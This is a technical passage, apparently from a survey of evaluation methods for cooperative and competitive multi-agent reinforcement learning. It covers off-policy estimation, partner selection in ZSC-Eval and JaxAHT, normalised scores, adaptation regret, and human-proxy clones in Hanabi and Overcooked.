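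Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the recorded player's probabilities from the same games often gave a lower error than using the true ones. For example, if the coin-flipper played left in 60 out of 100 single rounds with the always-left partner, a weight of 1/0.5 would give the fixed agent an estimated score of 1.2 points per round. Its true score is 1, which a weight of 1/0.6 gives exactly because it corrects for the extra lefts. This advantage depends on the tester's model of the player being roughly right. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot with 23 recorded sessions, in which the researchers had to reconstruct how likely a language-model coach had been to choose each tool and style of reply. Their probabilities for the choice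 of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They valued each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations.

Weighting cannot correct for a move that the recorded player never made. If the games with the copying partner had been recorded by a player who always chose right, every weight for the fixed agent would be zero, so the estimate would be zero when the true score is 9. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any method. It describes two three-player games that differ only in what the first player earns by choosing a particular action. Switching to that action would bring 0.50 points on average in one game and 0.55 in the other. The first player never chooses it in the record, so the two games produce identical data. Any rule that uses the data to tell the games apart must be wrong at least half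 the time in one of them.

Rare moves cause a milder form of the same problem. If the recorded player makes a move one time in 20, a payoff model's errors about that move can matter 20 times as much for an agent that always makes it. A model that predicts recorded play well can therefore be poor at predicting what happens when a player deviates. Wang and colleagues score payoff models on the deviations themselves, and decline to choose a model when the record doesn't cover them. Their method declined to choose in all 61,440 test cases with missing moves and made a choice in 92 per cent of the others. They also tested it on 2,048 random games that none of the candidate models could represent exactly, choosing by ordinary prediction error whenever the method declined. This did better on average than always choosing by prediction error, but worse in about a quarter of the games. Declining to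 choose is probably the most useful part of the method, since a plain importance-sampling estimate gives no warning when the relevant games are missing.

### Environments that the agent changes

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) addresses change from one game to the next without multiplying weights over the whole series of games. It distinguishes passive change, such as a partner's drift, from active change, such as a partner's learning.

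Their main example is a robot that does a job every day by walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. A tester who assumes the robot's choices don't cause the wear will find running better every day and recommend it, although walking earns more over time.

The OPEN method first uses ordinary importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have scored in each recorded game. These estimates may fall over time, but at the rate caused by the old policy. To estimate how the new policy would change later games, OPEN also applies the weight for one game to the estimated score in the next. It then fits a rule that predicts each score from the one before. Noise in the earlier score would make the fitted trend too flat, so OPEN first smooths that score using the one before it. Finally, it applies the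 rule repeatedly to predict scores in future games. In a test with 2,000 days of data from a robot that mostly walked, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster under a policy that ran more often.

Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with simpler estimators on this robot and three other simulations: a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, a diabetes patient whose body changes over time, and a fleet of air ambulances that undergoes both kinds of change. An estimator that ignored change got worse as change got faster. One designed for passive change did better, but OPEN usually did better still, even on the diabetes task, where all the change was passive. When change was very fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its total error was high.

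None of these simulations contains another player. The method assumes that the new policy's current score is enough to predict how that score will change next, which is harder to accept when another player is learning. Suppose that a partner plays right in every round until it has seen three whole games of nothing but left, and copies from then on. The fixed agent scores 0, 0, 0 and then 9, so a score of 0 is followed by another 0 after the first game but by 9 after the third. Chandak and colleagues allow the prediction to use several past scores, which would cover this partner, but a tester would have to know how many to include. The weights are also a problem because OPEN multiplies those of two consecutive games, and for the coin-flipper's records the product can reach $2^{20}$, or more than a million.

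Purely passive drift is easier to handle. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) presents a method for estimating a policy's future value under both gradual and sudden change. The method was more accurate than earlier ones in experiments on synthetic data and real recommendation records. It suits a partner whose habits change with the season or the hour, but not one who changes because of the agent.

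### Estimating the worst case from records

In a competitive game, the next opponent may play very differently from the recorded one. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) argues that a score against one particular opponent is then not worth estimating. It instead estimates exploitability, which measures how much a pair of policies could lose to the opponents that do best against them. The method searches over possible opponents, using the same records to estimate the result against each one. Because the opponent changes too, its probabilities no longer cancel, so each weight has to include a ratio for both players, and the record has to cover the moves of both.

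Abe and Kaneko reduce the variance by combining weights with a learned model of the game. The model predicts the rewards and the weights correct only its mistakes, so large weights distort the estimate less when the model is good. They tested this in a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors whose second-round payoffs depend on the first result. With 250 recorded games, plain importance sampling had a typical error of 36.6, compared with 6.5 and 9.0 for the two combined estimators. With 1,000 games, the errors were 15.5, 4.4 and 4.3. The model without weights had an error of 4.9, so most of the improvement came from the model. A two-round game is also about as favourable to importance sampling as a sequential game can be, since the variance generally grows exponentially with length.

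They also used the estimates to pick policies for a small simulated game of soccer, again from 250 recorded games. The recorded first player had beaten the recorded second player 49 per cent of the time, and the policy that the best estimator picked for the first player beat that opponent 92 per cent of the time. But the choice was fairly easy, because every candidate mixed a nearly optimal policy with random moves, and the estimator mainly had to favour candidates with less randomness. The candidates also chose their moves from the current state alone, so the test left out reactive opponents.

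Later work on learning from such records relaxes some requirements and tightens others. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) doesn't need to know the logging policies, and judges an agent against an opponent that knows its policy perfectly. But it requires the record to contain the full state of the game, including each player's private information. An auction platform has such records, but people playing cards at a table don't. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that an equilibrium can be impossible to learn from recorded play when one player can steer the game into states outside the record, as in Tang and colleagues' game.

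For agents that write text, even listing the possible moves is impractical. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on records from unknown language models, then runs the new agent inside that model. This method uses no weights, so it avoids the problem of extremely large ones, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation. If the game includes a partner, the model has to simulate the partner too, and the partner's simulated responses to moves that the recorded players rarely made are guesses.

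## Choosing fixed partners and scaling the scores

In static evaluation the ego agent plays new games, so its partners answer its own moves and its mistakes have their real consequences. The tester needs neither importance weights nor a record that happens to contain the right moves. What the tester does need is a set of fixed partners, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_n$, and the usual result is the agent's average score over that set:

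$$\bar J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J(\pi, \sigma_j)$$

The rules of a game don't determine which partners belong in the set. In the 10-round matching game, the fixed agent, which always plays left, scores 10 with the always-left partner and 0 with the always-right partner. The following agent, which repeats its partner's last move, scores 10 and 9, because it loses only the opening round with the always-right partner. The averages over these two partners are 5 and 9.5. A set of nine always-left partners and one always-right partner would give 9 and 9.9, and a set of only always-left partners would give 10 for both agents. Each average is correct for its own mix of partners, so a static score means little without the list of partners.

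### Where fixed partners come from

The easiest way to get partners is self-play, in which an agent learns a game by trial and error with copies of itself. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and its random choices, produces another partner. In Hanabi, separate runs produced agents that could barely score together, but in Overcooked the agents can be much alike. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of self-play agents trained from different seeds and found them similar.

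Fixed test partners can favor an agent that trained with similar partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP), a common training method, starts with a group of self-play agents, keeps older versions of each, and then trains the ego agent with all of them. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that FCP did especially well with test partners from ordinary independent training, probably because they resembled its training partners.

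Checkpoints are older versions of an agent that researchers save partway through training, and they are a convenient source of weaker partners. An agent that has only played with experts may not know what to do with a cook who wanders about, and testing it with a checkpoint shows this with almost no extra work. But a checkpoint probably shares some habits with the finished agent from the same run, so checkpoints add more variety in skill than in style.

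Researchers can also write partners by hand. *JaxAHT* includes foragers that always go for the nearest food or the food with the lowest level, others that plan a fixed order before the game starts, and Overcooked cooks that specialise in onions or in plates. One of its Hanabi programs, "Flawed", gives hints only at random and sometimes makes risky plays. A tester knows exactly what a handwritten partner does and, for some of the foragers, can program the ideal teammate to find the highest possible score. But rules take a lot of work to write, and in a complicated game they may cover only a few styles of play.

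A compromise is to train the partner with an altered reward. The researcher adds a bonus or penalty for some event, such as picking up a plate, so that the partner learns to seek or avoid it. This takes less work than writing rules for the partner's behaviour, because the researcher specifies only which events to reward or penalise.

Other methods train partners to be incompatible, so that each does well with its own training partner and badly with everyone else's. It is a fair test if a partner lowers a stranger's score by using an unfamiliar convention, but not if it sabotages the game by refusing to cooperate as soon as play becomes unfamiliar. Wang, Rahman and colleagues demonstrated this sabotage in a five-step game where either player can choose a move that costs the team a point and ends the game. They trained each partner to widen the gap between the best score possible with it and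 the score the current ego agent gets with it. These partners chose the sabotaging move almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible positions. When the researchers also rewarded the partners for remaining good teammates in every position that came up in training, the sabotage almost disappeared.

The distinction is easy to miss because a saboteur can have an excellent best response. The *ROTATE* paper gives the example of a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but shuts down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A partner that keeps its distance scores highly, but after one wrong step no partner can score, so a test with this robot would mainly measure whether the ego agent happened to stay away.

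Most recent test sets combine partners from several sources. For each of their six main tasks, Wang, Rahman and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 partners from training runs with varied seeds and rewards, a method that seeks incompatible partners, and hand-written rules. They then removed any that added no variety. Partners trained on human games are another option, and an important one when the agent is meant to work with people.

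### Partners that need the same response

A test with many partners can still be narrow. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which two players earn a reward by going to the same landmark, A or B. Several partners that all walk to A by different routes look varied, but the best response to every one of them is to go to A. Rahman and colleagues call such differences between partners "superficial". An agent that always goes to A would score perfectly with these partners but fail with any partner that preferred B.

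Cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs, can reveal this. The tester records the results in a cross-play matrix, where each cell holds the average score of one pairing. In the version that Rahman and colleagues use, the rows are partners and the columns are the best responses to those partners. Here is the matrix for the matching game, with an extra partner, "mostly-left", that plays left 60 per cent of the time:

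| Partner | Best response to always-left | Best response to always-right | Best response to mostly-left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always-right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mostly-left | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The diagonal shows how well each partner does with its own best response. A high score there means that some agent can work with that partner. Low scores off the diagonal mean that the partners need different responses. The outer two columns are identical because the best response to both left-leaning partners is to play left every time. Testing with the mostly-left partner as well as the always-left one therefore adds nothing, although the two behave quite differently.

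Low scores off the diagonal can also be misleading, because two partners may play in nearly the same way while their best responses, each trained with only one of them, fail at the slightest change. *JaxAHT* therefore also checks behaviour, using a classifier trained to recognise, from the moves in a game, which partner and best response were playing. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, the classifier's internal representations of the pairs fell into largely separate clusters. This is some reassurance that the partners differ, but a classifier trained to tell pairs apart will pick up any habit that separates them, including ones that make no difference to a teammate.

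Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, use a simpler matrix for Hanabi in which the partners play with each other. They measure the strength of a set of $n$ partners by the average of the partners' highest achievable scores, as a fraction of the maximum of 25. They measure its diversity by

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{C_{ij}}{25}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the score of partners $i$ and $j$ together. If every pair scored zero, $D$ would be 1. They built three sets of five partners with strengths of 0.94 to 0.96 and diversities of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78. Even the most diverse set has two agents from the same training method that score 19 with each other, so a high average can leave a near-duplicate in place. The measure also needs the strength figure beside it, because five agents playing at random would look extremely diverse.

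### How ZSC-Eval builds its partner set

Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined several of these ideas into a procedure for testing zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without any practice together. The tester does the following:

1. Draw a reward at random. This is the game's ordinary reward plus a weighted count of certain events, $r_w = r + \phi \cdot w$, where $\phi$ records which events have just happened and $w$ holds the weights. Limits on the size and number of the weights rule out the strangest behaviour, and the ordinary reward discourages sabotage.
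2. Train a partner on this reward alongside another agent that receives only the ordinary reward. The other agent becomes an approximate best response to the partner. Repeat with new weights until there is a large pool of pairs.
3. Let each pair play, and count the events in the best response's play. Choose the partners whose best responses differ most.
4. For each chosen partner, add an earlier checkpoint with which the best response scores about half as much.
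5. Train a best response to every partner in the final set, and record its score.
6. Have the ego agent play with every partner, and divide its score by the best response's.

For step 3, the tester puts each best response's event counts into a vector $\theta_i$ and computes the matrix of dot products $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. The diversity of the set is the determinant of this matrix, which is zero when two vectors are identical and grows as their directions diverge.

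In the matching game, the events could be playing left and playing right. The best responses to the always-left and always-right partners have counts of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix} = 10{,}000$$

The always-left and mostly-left partners have the same best response, with counts of (10, 0) against each, so the determinant is 0. If the tester had used the partners' own average counts, (10, 0) and (6, 4), the determinant would have been 1,600, and the pair would have looked usefully diverse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that in Overcooked, choosing partners by best responses gave sets with more varied best responses than choosing by the partners' own behaviour.

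There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the procedure draws many at random, favouring those with high determinants, and keeps the best. The result depends on a hand-written list of events. If the list leaves out an event that matters, two partners that need different responses could look the same. With this formula, the determinant is also always zero for a set with more partners than kinds of event, so a short list limits how many partners the method can usefully compare.

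The choice of test partners changed the rankings a good deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared five training methods on the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit. With self-play agents as partners, COLE came first and HSP fourth. With ZSC-Eval's partners, HSP came first and COLE fourth, as they did with human players. HSP trains its agents with partners that have hidden preferences, much like ZSC-Eval's partners. This resemblance may explain some of HSP's lead in that test, but not its first place with human players.

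The layout also affects how well a test separates the methods. On Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the most common Overcooked layouts, all the methods scored about the same, and even plain self-play did well. Differences appeared on layouts where the cooks had to share more space and equipment, and they grew when the researchers added more recipes. In a football game with three attackers, self-play scored 0.20 of the best response, and five of the other six methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81 with overlapping margins of error. The test showed that self-play was worse than the rest, but it couldn't rank the leading methods.

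### Dividing by the best response

Suppose the tester adds the coin-flipping partner to the matching game. Every agent can expect 5 points with it, whatever the agent does.

| Agent | Always-left | Always-right | Coin-flipping | Mean | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Following | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.97 |
| Best response to each partner | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.33 | 1 |

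The following agent's mean has fallen from 9.5 to 8, although it plays as well as before. The best-response-normalised score corrects for this by dividing each score by the best response's score with the same partner. The following agent then gets 1, 0.9 and 1, averaging 0.97. The fixed agent gets 1, 0 and 1, averaging 0.67.

Adding the coin-flipper raised the fixed agent's normalised mean from 0.5 over the first two partners to 0.67, because no agent can do badly with that partner. It also narrowed the gap between the agents from 0.45 to 0.30, and a few more coin-flippers would bring both means close to 1. Normalising removes the penalty for meeting a weak partner, but it can't make that partner informative. Subtracting the ego agent's score from the best response's score, instead of dividing, avoids giving agents credit for partners with whom every agent does well. Wang, Rahman and colleagues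 call this difference the cooperative regret. With the always-right partner, it is 10 for the fixed agent and 1 for the following agent, and with the other two partners it is 0 for both. Each uninformative partner still lowers the average regret over the set.

The following agent's 0.97 is also the highest average that any agent could get with this set. A best response is matched to its partner before the game starts, but an ego agent has to guess in the opening round, and a guess that suits the always-left partner loses a point with the always-right one. In a one-round game, guessing would lose half the available points across these two partners. A normalised score below 1 may therefore reflect the points lost while finding out who the partner is, and that loss differs between games.

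Normalising can also reverse a ranking. In an Overcooked test with one skilled and one clumsy partner, the best response might earn 200 with the skilled partner and 20 with the clumsy one. If Agent A earns 200 and 0 with these partners, and Agent B earns 160 and 20, Agent A has the higher raw mean (100 against 90) but the lower normalised mean (0.5 against 0.9). The raw mean is the better measure if the tester cares about total soup delivered. The normalised mean counts both partners equally, so it is better if the tester cares about how well the agent works with every partner.

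*ZSC-Eval* normalised scores against those of the best response and found that existing methods did worse with the more skilled half of the partners than with the less skilled half. Raw scores could have hidden this difference. Training with larger groups of partners also helped less with the skilled ones. The researchers suggest that the training methods don't produce enough varied experts to learn from.

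ZSC-Eval combines the fractions using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a freak result can't move the score much. But an agent that fails completely with one partner in five can then score as high as one that never fails. When the agent being tested is adaptive, those failures may be the most interesting results.

### The JaxAHT benchmark

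*JaxAHT*, published in September 2026, applies these methods to a large comparison. Its test partners include hand-written programs, agents trained independently and agents trained to be incompatible. Some partners are derived from human play. The benchmark covers Level-Based Foraging on two grid sizes, two Overcooked layouts (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring) and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. It leaves out Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages because ZSC-Eval found that they barely distinguished the methods.

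Each training method has settings, such as its learning rate, that can greatly change the results. For most methods and tasks, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings and picked the one that scored highest with a separate group of validation partners. These partners appeared neither in training nor in the final test, so the settings couldn't be fitted to the test partners. The researchers also gave comparable methods the same amount of practice. They could try this many combinations because the library does many training runs at once on one graphics processor. Training 300 agents with one method took 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours with the older software.

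No method was best on every task. FCP, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. CoMeDi trains partners with incompatible conventions, and ROTATE keeps creating new partners that the current ego agent handles badly. ROTATE's own paper had reported that ROTATE scored highest on five of six tasks. Both papers come largely from the University of Texas at Austin, so rivalry between groups probably doesn't explain the difference. The two papers used different tasks, test partners and tuning. The researchers were surprised that FCP did so well, because later methods were designed to fix its weaknesses. They suspect that earlier comparisons gave the methods less equal amounts of computing.

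Training and testing still overlap somewhat, because the test set contains agents made by CoMeDi and independently trained agents, which resemble FCP's training partners. This may have helped both methods, but it can't fully explain their results, because the test set also includes partners from BRDiv and LBRDiv, and neither of those methods was among the leaders.

The other main result is that partner modelling helped in some games but not others. Two of the methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, train a network to summarise the partner from the history of play and feed this summary to the ego agent. The researchers compared them with a plain agent that had a memory but no special training to model its partner. In Level-Based Foraging, all three scored about the same. In small Hanabi, the two modelling methods did markedly worse. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than the plain agent, and LIAM did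 better than the plain agent on Cramped Room.

The researchers attribute this to the cooks having to take complementary roles. If the partner carries onions, the best response is to handle the plates, so a small fact about the partner changes almost everything the ego agent should do. In the other games, an agent with a memory may learn enough about its partner just by trying to score, and the extra training goal may interfere. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it directly, and two Overcooked layouts are weak evidence about roles in general.

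Margins of error in this kind of benchmark cover less than they appear to. *ROTATE* computes them by resampling the training runs separately for each partner, so they show how much the score might change if the agent were trained again. They don't address the broader question of how much the score might change with a different set of partners.

### When the best response isn't the best

Dividing by the best response's score requires knowing that score. In most games nobody can calculate it exactly, so *JaxAHT* estimates it. For each partner, the researchers trained an agent with that partner alone for 10 million steps, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO. They then paired each of these agents with every partner and took the highest score any of them reached with a partner as the estimate for that partner.

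Some of the adaptive agents in the benchmark beat these estimates, even though they had never met the partners before. This is probably because it can be hard to learn from a single partner. If a cook rarely puts itself in a position to cooperate, an agent that learns from scratch with it may seldom get a reward and never find the good strategy. An agent that has practised with many partners already knows how to make soup and only has to adjust to the new one.

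If the estimate of the best possible score is too low, the scaled scores will be too high. Suppose the tester's best response to the always-right partner had learned to play right in only eight rounds out of ten. The following agent would then score 9/8, or 1.125, and appear to do better than is possible. With a single partner, the order of the agents would stay the same, because the tester divides all their scores by the same number. In an average over several partners, though, the always-right partner would count for more than it should.

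For the final benchmark, the researchers raised each estimate to the highest score anyone had reached with that partner. This removes fractions above 1, but it makes the scale depend on which agents took part. If a stronger agent later beats an old estimate, the other agents' normalised scores with that partner will fall even though they play the same way. Normalised scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same partners and reference scores, so it is useful to publish the raw scores too.

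### How quickly an agent adapts to a fixed partner

An average score doesn't show how long the agent took to get there. Nekoei and colleagues let an agent go on training with a new partner whose policy never changes, and add up what it loses along the way. After $T$ games, the adaptation regret of agent $i$ with partner $j$ is

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

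where $C_{ij}^t$ is the score in game $t$ and $C_j^*$ is the highest score to aim for with that partner. They mostly set $C_j^*$ to 25, the maximum in Hanabi, but also consider the best response's score or the partner's score with a copy of itself.

The ranking can depend on how many games the tester runs. Suppose two agents each play a series of matching games with the always-right partner. A slow starter scores 0 in the first three games and 10 in each game after that, while the other agent flips a coin in every game and averages 5. After five games, the slow starter has a regret of 30 and the coin-flipper 25. After ten games, the slow starter's regret is still 30, but the coin-flipper's is 50. A five-game test would therefore rank the coin-flipper first, even though only the slow starter adapted.

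Nekoei and colleagues found something similar in Hanabi. They tested off-belief learning (OBL), which is designed for cooperation with strangers, and independent Q-learning (IQL), a simple method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. OBL agents do very well with separately trained agents of their own kind but poorly with others. With the most diverse set of partners, IQL and OBL started level. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but OBL overtook it after 200,000. With the less diverse sets, OBL began much lower, so part of its regret came from its poor start and not from slow learning. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also show the scores at several points during training, which are easier to interpret than total regret.

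All the methods needed many games, often millions, to adapt well. Their speed also depended strongly on ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of games run in parallel. Programs can play that many games with each other, but a person wouldn't play 20,000 games of Hanabi while a partner improved. Some agents aim to adapt within a game or two, such as Shih and colleagues', which refits only a small part of its network, and the following agent, which changes its moves without learning anything. A tester can use the same formula for these agents by counting rounds instead of games.

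### The worst opponent in the set

In competitive games, an average over partners has another weakness. Opponents can choose whom to play and how, so an agent that beats most of them may still have a flaw that one of them exploits. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II only from recorded human games. The researchers evaluate these agents in new games against seven fixed opponents, consisting of a program built into the game and six agents they trained themselves. The games cover ten maps, and each player's race is picked at random from the game's three.

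They report three figures. One is the win rate against the built-in program. Another is the Elo rating, a scale from chess on which an agent with rating $e_p$ should beat one with rating $e_q$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(e_q-e_p)/400}}$$

The seven opponents have fixed ratings, with the built-in program at 1000, and a new agent gets the rating that best fits its results against them. The last figure, robustness, is the agent's lowest win rate against any of the seven. (The paper defines it in words as one minus this rate, but its results only make sense as the rate itself, since an agent that won every game has a robustness of 100 per cent.) Four of the six trained agents did as follows:

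| Agent | Win rate against the built-in program | Elo rating | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised, with search during play | 95% | 1578 | 50% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 1548 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned behaviour cloning | 95% | 1485 | 36% |
| Behaviour cloning | 88% | 1380 | 25% |

Against the built-in program alone, the agent that searches ahead looks no better than fine-tuned behaviour cloning, but results against the other opponents show that it is clearly stronger. Its robustness of 50 per cent is the highest that any of the seven agents can have, because each also plays against itself. AlphaStar Supervised, an older agent, beat the built-in program 75 per cent of the time, but its robustness was only 8 per cent.

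An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent the cycles that occur in StarCraft, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also can't give a finite rating to an agent that always wins. AlphaStar Final, which learned through live games with far more computing power, had a robustness of 100 per cent, and comparing two such agents would require stronger opponents. Robustness covers only the seven opponents in the set. Finding the opponent that does best against an agent would require a search, which researchers attempt when they estimate exploitability.

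Mathieu and colleagues' tuning also has a flaw. Because the full test takes a lot of computation, they choose settings and drop unpromising agents by testing against the built-in program, which is also one of the seven final opponents. The win rate against it may therefore slightly overstate the agents' strength. JaxAHT avoids this by using separate validation partners.

The lowest score is also useful in cooperative games if the tester first divides each score by the best response's score with the same partner. Otherwise, a partner that no agent can do well with would determine every agent's lowest score. Over the always-left, always-right and coin-flipping partners, the fixed agent's lowest normalised score is 0 and the following agent's is 0.9. Adding the copying partner, which reacts to the agent's moves, removes the following agent's lead. The following agent scores 0 with it, because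 the two keep swapping moves, while the fixed agent scores 9 out of a possible 10. Both agents then have a lowest score of 0 and the same average over the four partners, 6 points raw and 0.725 normalised.

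## Fixed partners built from human records

An agent can do well with other programs and still be a bad partner for a person. Games with people are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly, so researchers often replace the person with a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play. They can run thousands of games with the proxy and test every agent with the same partner.

### Cloning a player

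Researchers usually start with behaviour cloning. They give a neural network what a recorded player could see at each moment and train it to raise the probability of the move the player made. The training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the offline test, but to fit the partner instead of scoring the ego agent.

A clone can either draw its moves at random from its probabilities or always make the most likely move. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, cloned players from about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games on the website BoardGameArena. The human games averaged 15.88 points, while two copies of the clone playing together averaged 19.72. They attribute this partly to the clone always making the most likely move, which is rarely a blunder, so a clone can play more steadily than the people it copies.

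Most clones learn from many people at once, because one person rarely plays enough games. Suppose half the players in a record of the matching game always play left and the other half always play right. A clone with no memory gets the lowest loss by giving each move a probability of 0.5, so it becomes the coin-flipping partner. No agent can average more than 5 points with it, although a good agent could score 10 with any of the real players. A clone that remembers its own moves would flip a coin in the opening round and then repeat that move. The agent that follows its partner's moves averages 9.5 points with this clone, as it does with the real players.

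Memory doesn't help the clone when the ego agent creates a situation that never came up in the recorded games. If two recorded cooks always circle the kitchen clockwise, the data doesn't show what either would do if they met head-on. An ego agent that walks anticlockwise soon meets the clone this way, and the clone's network has to extrapolate to choose a move. A person would probably step aside, but the clone may keep walking into the ego agent until time runs out.

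Carroll and colleagues established the use of clones in this research with their 2019 Overcooked study, in which they trained agents as best responses to a clone. Researchers still use the recordings from that study. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues split them to make two clones for each kitchen layout, one for training and one for testing, so that no agent practised with its test partner. Each test clone learned from only three to five recorded trials of about 1,200 steps.

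### A static test with cloned cooks

Shih and colleagues used the same recordings for their static test. They cloned partners from the human games, let five adaptive agents play with them, and measured the reward before and after each agent adapted. These are the averages over five kitchen layouts:

| Agent | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank (their own) | 21 ± 2 | 24 ± 2 |
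| Non-linear, with an unrestricted description of the partner | 21 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 |
| Multi-task, one network that also receives the partner's identity | 23 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Modular, separate networks for the task and the partner | 17 ± 2 | 19 ± 2 |
| Meta-learning, trained to improve after one update | 7 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 |

A soup is worth 20 points, so even the best agent averaged little more than one soup per game. Shih and colleagues attribute the low rewards to the clones, which struggled in unfamiliar states. They also note that the results follow the same trend as the offline test, but the trend is weak. If the margins are standard errors, the difference between any two of the top three scores (24, 22 and 21) has a standard error of about 2.8, and those scores differ by at most 3 points. The test shows that the meta-learning agent did worse than the others, but it gives little evidence about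 the order of the top three. The changes from adapting are just as small, so the table is weak evidence that any agent adapted.

Adaptation was easier to see in a static test where the partners already existed as programs. Two players push a particle across a plane towards a target, and it moves by the sum of their pushes. After 200 steps with a new partner, the multi-task agent's reward rose from 274 to 300 and the low-rank agent's from 297 to 303, with margins of 4. The partners scored 313 with copies of themselves. This game is much simpler than Overcooked, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the explanation that the cloned cooks made adaptation hard to see. When a clone stands still with an onion in its hands, a helpful ego agent and a useless one both score nothing. The best response's score with each clone would have shown how much reward was achievable.

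### Letting the clone practise

Dizdarević and colleagues tried to repair this weakness in the Hanabi proxies they built for their challenge. They started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Their clones are networks with a memory, so each move depends on everything the player has seen in that game. During training they shuffled the five colours, because the colours are interchangeable under the rules. After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with copies of itself, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score. They selected the two best designs for each number of players, for a total of four clones.

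Each clone then became the starting point for a proxy, which practised with copies of itself for 5 billion steps. Practice teaches a player to recover from odd positions, but it also tends to produce private conventions. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the clone and trained the proxy to minimise

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

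Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm, which pushes the proxy towards higher scores. The KL divergence grows especially fast when the proxy gives almost no probability to a move that the clone often makes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

In a separate two-player experiment, the researchers trained several agents from a single clone, varying only the weight. The clone predicted 67 per cent of the moves in human games it had not trained on.

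| Weight $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games scoring zero out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

With no penalty, the agent learned to play competently but not like a human. It never scored zero with a copy of itself, but it predicted only a third of human moves and played badly with the clone it had started from. With a penalty weight of 0.7, it still played like the clone and kept some of the clone's fragility. The weights used for two-player games lie in the sensible part of this range. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with three players, so there is less evidence for the lower weights they used in three-player games.

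The same drift appears in driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents learned to drive effectively with or without a penalty of this kind, but without it their choices grew less like those of human drivers throughout training.

The table doesn't show that the penalty fails to make the proxy play like a human in positions that no recorded person reached, because the clone's probabilities there are guesses. The proxy learned whatever it does well in such positions by playing with itself. An unfamiliar ego agent is likely to cause these positions.

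### How well the proxies match the records

Practice almost eliminated the clones' collapses:

| | Clone's average score | Proxy's average score | Clone's games scoring zero | Proxy's games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, design 1 | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, design 2 | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three players, design 1 | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three players, design 2 | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

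The proxies scored slightly below the people in the records, who averaged 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three. Reaching these scores made the proxies less accurate at predicting human moves. On games kept out of training, their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent with two players and from 51 to 44 per cent with three.

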